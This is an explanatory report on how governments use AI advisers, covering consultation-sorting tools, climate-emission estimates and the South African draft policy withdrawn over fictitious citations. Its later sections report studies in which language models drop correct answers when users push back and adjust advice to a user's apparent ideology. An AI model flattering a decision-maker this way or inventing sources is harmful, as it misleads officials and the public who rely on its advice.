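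Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that by 2035 AI could save several times as much greenhouse gas as all data centres emit. Their figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, per year:

| | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in electricity | 1.8 | AI raises the share of their capacity that solar and wind power deliver by up to 20% |
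| Saved in meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | AI makes substitutes tastier and, in the high estimate, as cheap as the originals |
| Saved in cars | 0.5–0.6 | AI increases car sharing and makes electric cars cheaper |
| Total saved | 3.2–5.4 | |
| Emitted by data centres | 0.4–1.6 | |

These are estimates of what AI could do if people adopted it widely for these purposes. For meat substitutes, for example, the researchers rated how affordable, attractive and accessible they would be with and without AI, then used growth curves from earlier technologies to turn the ratings into market shares. In the high estimate, AI raises the substitutes' share from 8–14 percent to 27–50 percent. More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes depends on AI changing what people eat.

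The conclusion depends on such assumptions. If AI improved solar and wind by 5 percent instead of 20, the savings shrank in proportion, and diets stayed the same, the total savings would fall to about 1 billion tonnes, which is within the range for data centre emissions. AI would then reduce emissions overall only if data centres grew slowly or ran on cleaner power.

Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, such as people travelling more because shared cars make trips cheaper, and any help AI gives to polluting industries. Both could reduce the savings. On the other hand, they cover only three sectors and assume electricity will not become cleaner, which probably makes the data centre figure too high. Outsiders cannot easily check the calculations, because the data are not public. Six of the eight researchers work at Systemiq, the firm that holds the data.

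Even if the total is right, it does not justify every data centre, because the savings come from a few uses while all uses produce emissions. A government can support AI that balances a power grid and still ask whether a new data centre for other purposes is worth the electricity and water it would use.

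## Language models as advisers to ministers and civil servants

Ministers and civil servants can ask a language model almost anything, whereas a monsoon forecast or a list of sites to inspect answers one narrow question. They mainly use language models to find evidence, list policy options, sort replies to public consultations, and draft documents. Unlike AI mediators, these tools assist officials, who decide what to do with the results.

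### Finding evidence faster

Policy Atlas, a tool from the British foundation Nesta, finds and summarises research on policies from around the world. Officials often start with a few familiar options, and the tool is meant to show them what other countries have tried and how well it worked.

*What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of an AI tool with 40 users at the UK Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office. Users had access to the tool for several weeks and worked on live policy questions. They mostly valued it for orienting themselves quickly and comparing countries. One research officer at the health department said it had saved a lot of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

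Suppose an official has ten hours before a deadline, spends five of them finding ten studies, and reads each for half an hour. If a tool finds 30 studies in one hour, the official has nine hours left, or 18 minutes per study. The briefing will cover more countries, but the official is more likely to miss that a scheme worked only because of conditions that don't exist in Britain. The official could instead read the ten best studies for 54 minutes each, if the tool ranks them well.

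The evidence from the pilots is weak. It consists of usage data, messages and short interviews, which the tool's own developers collected. The developers report no comparison with officials who worked without the tool, and no measure of whether briefings or decisions improved.

### Sorting replies to consultations

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse them:

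1. Consult looks for common themes in the replies to each question.
2. Officials edit the list of themes and approve it.
3. A language model assigns one or more themes to each reply.
4. Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the original replies.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the third step on a consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If Consult gives a reply themes A and B and a reviewer adds C, the tool has found two of three themes and both are right, which gives a score of 0.8. The main results were:

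| Comparison | Replies | Identical themes | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |

The evaluators concluded that Consult agreed with human reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed them only if they thought it necessary, which favours the tool. Suppose two reviewers each change the themes of 27 percent of replies, independently and never in the same way. Each agrees with Consult on 73 percent of replies, but they agree with each other only when both leave a reply unchanged, which happens on 53 percent of replies. The tool would look more reliable than the reviewers even if all their changes were sensible.

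Consult's scores on replies sent through a campaign website depended heavily on the test. When two people reviewed each reply, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below their score of 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with a single reviewer for each reply, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation does not explain the increase. The reviewers may have had a better list of themes, or they may have made fewer changes.

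The evaluation included a useful fairness check, in which Consult scored almost the same on replies from people who said they had a disability or health condition (0.819) as on those from people who said they did not (0.815). Its mistakes also had little effect on how themes ranked by frequency, moving them half a place on average.

However, that ranking left out themes found in fewer than 5 percent of replies. Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of replies, or about 3,200, as making a point not on the list. Because a consultation is not a vote, a rare point can be the most important one. For example, if one carer notices that a new rule would accidentally cut off people in hospital, that reply may be more useful to a minister than a thousand that call the reform unfair.

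Other evaluations also suggest that models sort replies about as consistently as people do. Consult scored 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human coders on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The human coders scored 0.68 against one another, and the model scored 0.76 against itself. But a model can consistently make the same mistake. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a language model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human, so an unusual point could more easily be lost within a general theme.

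### Climate answers under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report called *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) covered it under a headline that warned of a "design flaw". The researchers tested up to 33 language models on nine sets of climate and environmental data and 656 questions about climate policy, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*. News coverage gives these results:

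| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Textbook questions about the climate | 88–96% (best models) |
| The effect of a single policy, such as a coal tax, on temperature | up to 94.5% |
| Whether a piece of evidence supports a claim | 71–77% (best models) |
| Whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects | 33.8% (average) |

The last question has three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. Ministers most need answers to this kind of question because governments adopt policies in packages. For example, a wind power subsidy will save less carbon if a carbon tax has already closed the coal plants.

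The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right. They started with simple disagreement and went on to claims of expertise and invented evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some could be pushed into agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of these reversals came at the first sign of disagreement. Still, a model that started with 90 percent of its answers right would end with 55 to 59 percent right, so it would keep most of its correct answers.

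In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found models much firmer on simple facts. They pushed eight models toward a particular answer three times in a row, and the models adopted the false answer in only 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts. On hard logic puzzles, the models gave way in 3.5 percent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle, and in 35.5 percent when they could not. A model that can only guess how two climate policies interact may therefore be more likely to accept a confident minister's mistaken view than a model that can work out the answer.

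The choice of model made a large difference on disputed policy questions, which have no answer to check. Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4 percent of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4 percent. Yang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. When they turned it up to the maximum for two of the models, neither gave way on any logic puzzle, but extended reasoning may not help with political questions.

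The two studies' results on facts are hard to reconcile. The climate researchers used harsher tactics, such as invented evidence, but most models that gave way did so before facing them. The climate questions may have been harder to check. Such tests also need a control in which nobody pushes back, because a model may change its answer when simply asked again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some earlier tests had no such control.

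### A minister who has already decided

An AI adviser that gives in when challenged is most dangerous to someone with a settled view, because that person will argue only with unwelcome answers. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that real users push back more when an AI challenges them, while the study's main simulated user objected to answers it judged wrong. Tests with simulated users may therefore underestimate this danger.

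Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister likes 100 policies, of which 50 would work and 50 would fail. The AI's first answer is right 90 percent of the time. The minister accepts every favourable answer and disputes every unfavourable one, and the AI gives way in 40 percent of the disputes:

| | Would work | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the AI supports at first | 45 | 5 |
| Policies it supports after the minister objects | 47 | 23 |

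The AI now supports 23 policies that would fail, up from 5. Its support was right 90 percent of the time before the minister objected, but only 67 percent afterwards. The minister may still feel more confident, because the policies seem to have survived a debate. The AI's first answer is honest here, unlike in Egorov and Sonin's model, but it does no good because the minister talks the AI out of it.

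Human officials also flatter ministers, but they have ways to resist. A senior British civil servant who thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value can ask for a written order before carrying it out, which leaves a record that Parliament can examine. If a chatbot drops its objection, there is no such record unless somebody keeps the conversation.

A chatbot that remembers a minister's earlier conversations could adjust its advice to suit the minister's views, even if the minister doesn't argue with it. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with two invented users, one who trusted scientists and one who said he disliked them and did not believe Covid-19 was real. The Nerve reports that the chatbots gave climate denial content to the sceptical user.

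Yang and colleagues recommend asking a model for evidence and competing arguments instead of a verdict, without revealing the preferred answer. In a ministry, an official who doesn't know what the minister wants could put the question to the model. The minister would then read the first answer and take any objections to a human expert.

### What leaders announce and what AI does

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement. He promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped citizens get documents from a government website. The decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a politician still held the legal power. Officials could also still write the conditions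 of a tender to suit one company, even if a system scored every bid impartially. The public can learn little from the title "minister" about which decisions, if any, the system makes.

Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, had described a much smaller role for AI a month earlier. He told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, LeChat, for a second opinion, for instance on what others had done. His critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. His description fits advisory AI exactly, but outsiders cannot tell how much the answers influenced him without seeing the conversations. Such conversations are sometimes released. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which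 podcasts he should appear on.

AI apparently had an unannounced role in South Africa's draft national AI policy, which the government published on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. According to African Insider, the department responsible at first maintained that the faulty references did not affect the policy's substance.

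On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. He confirmed that its reference list contained "various fictitious sources" and said this had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share of invented academic references at 10 percent or more. Malatsi called AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). The official statements establish that the sources were false, but AI's role in producing them is an inference, and it remains unclear from the statements whether AI also wrote any of the policy itself.

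The South African draft, which called for meaningful human oversight of AI, had passed through the department and the Cabinet before journalists checked its sources. They were able to check them because the government had published the draft. A confidential briefing for a minister gets no such check, so invented evidence could influence a decision without anyone finding out. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which material invented by AI embarrassed governments.

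The mistake also delayed the policy. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the new draft has slipped to March 2027. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief its members.

### Political slant and shared mistakes

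AI advice can also be slanted even when all its sources are real. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reviews audits that often find left-libertarian tendencies in language models. It also cites research in which models adjusted their agreement and confidence based on the user's apparent ideology in most conversations.

These findings are compatible. An official who asks a neutral question about child poverty may get the model's usual slant, which could affect whether it lists higher benefits or lower taxes first. A minister who reveals a political view may get advice that agrees with it. Two governments with opposite policies could then both believe that the same AI supports their policies. But audits of models' general political attitudes do not measure how slanted a briefing on a particular tax or pension would be. Asking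 for evidence on a fixed list of options leaves less room for slant than asking what the government should do.

Another risk is that many governments will consult the same few models. Suppose 20 governments each ask an adviser about a new climate policy, and each adviser has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the advisers' errors are independent, on average two governments get bad advice and can learn from the other 18. If all 20 use the same model and get the same answer, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 make the same mistake and have no better example to learn from.

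No study seems to have measured whether governments that use the same models adopt more similar policies. Governments copied one another long before AI, often on the advice of the same international organisations and consulting firms, and a tool that finds lesser-known foreign policies could make their choices more varied. The agents on the Habermolt website wrote more similar opinions when they had not consulted their users, which gives some reason to expect the opposite, but that evidence comes from online discussions rather than government decisions.

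Governments that share a model may also get advice of unequal quality. In the climate study, models answered an average of 88.6 percent of questions correctly in English, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. Many speakers of the languages with the worst results live in South Asia and East Africa, where communities are especially vulnerable to climate change, according to Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, quoted in Global Issues. An official in Tanzania could ask in English, but a farmers' group checking the government's claims in Swahili would get less accurate answers.

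### From better briefings to better policy

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of these studies traced a piece of advice to a decision and then to the decision's effect on incomes or emissions.

Such a study would be hard to do. The Colorado trial of risk scores could compare thousands of similar cases, but a minister makes far fewer decisions, which differ greatly. If 40 percent of policies failed without AI advice and 30 percent failed with it, researchers would need about 350 decisions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The effects of a pension reform or a new power grid may also take decades to appear, by which time the model will be out of date.

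Researchers could test the earlier steps much sooner. A department could randomly choose which policy questions its officials research with an AI tool. Experts could then check the briefings for false citations, missing options and overlooked effects on poor households, without knowing which ones officials had used the tool for. For consultations, two teams could analyse the same replies, one with Consult and one without seeing its themes, and researchers could check whether the two summaries would lead ministers to choose different policies.
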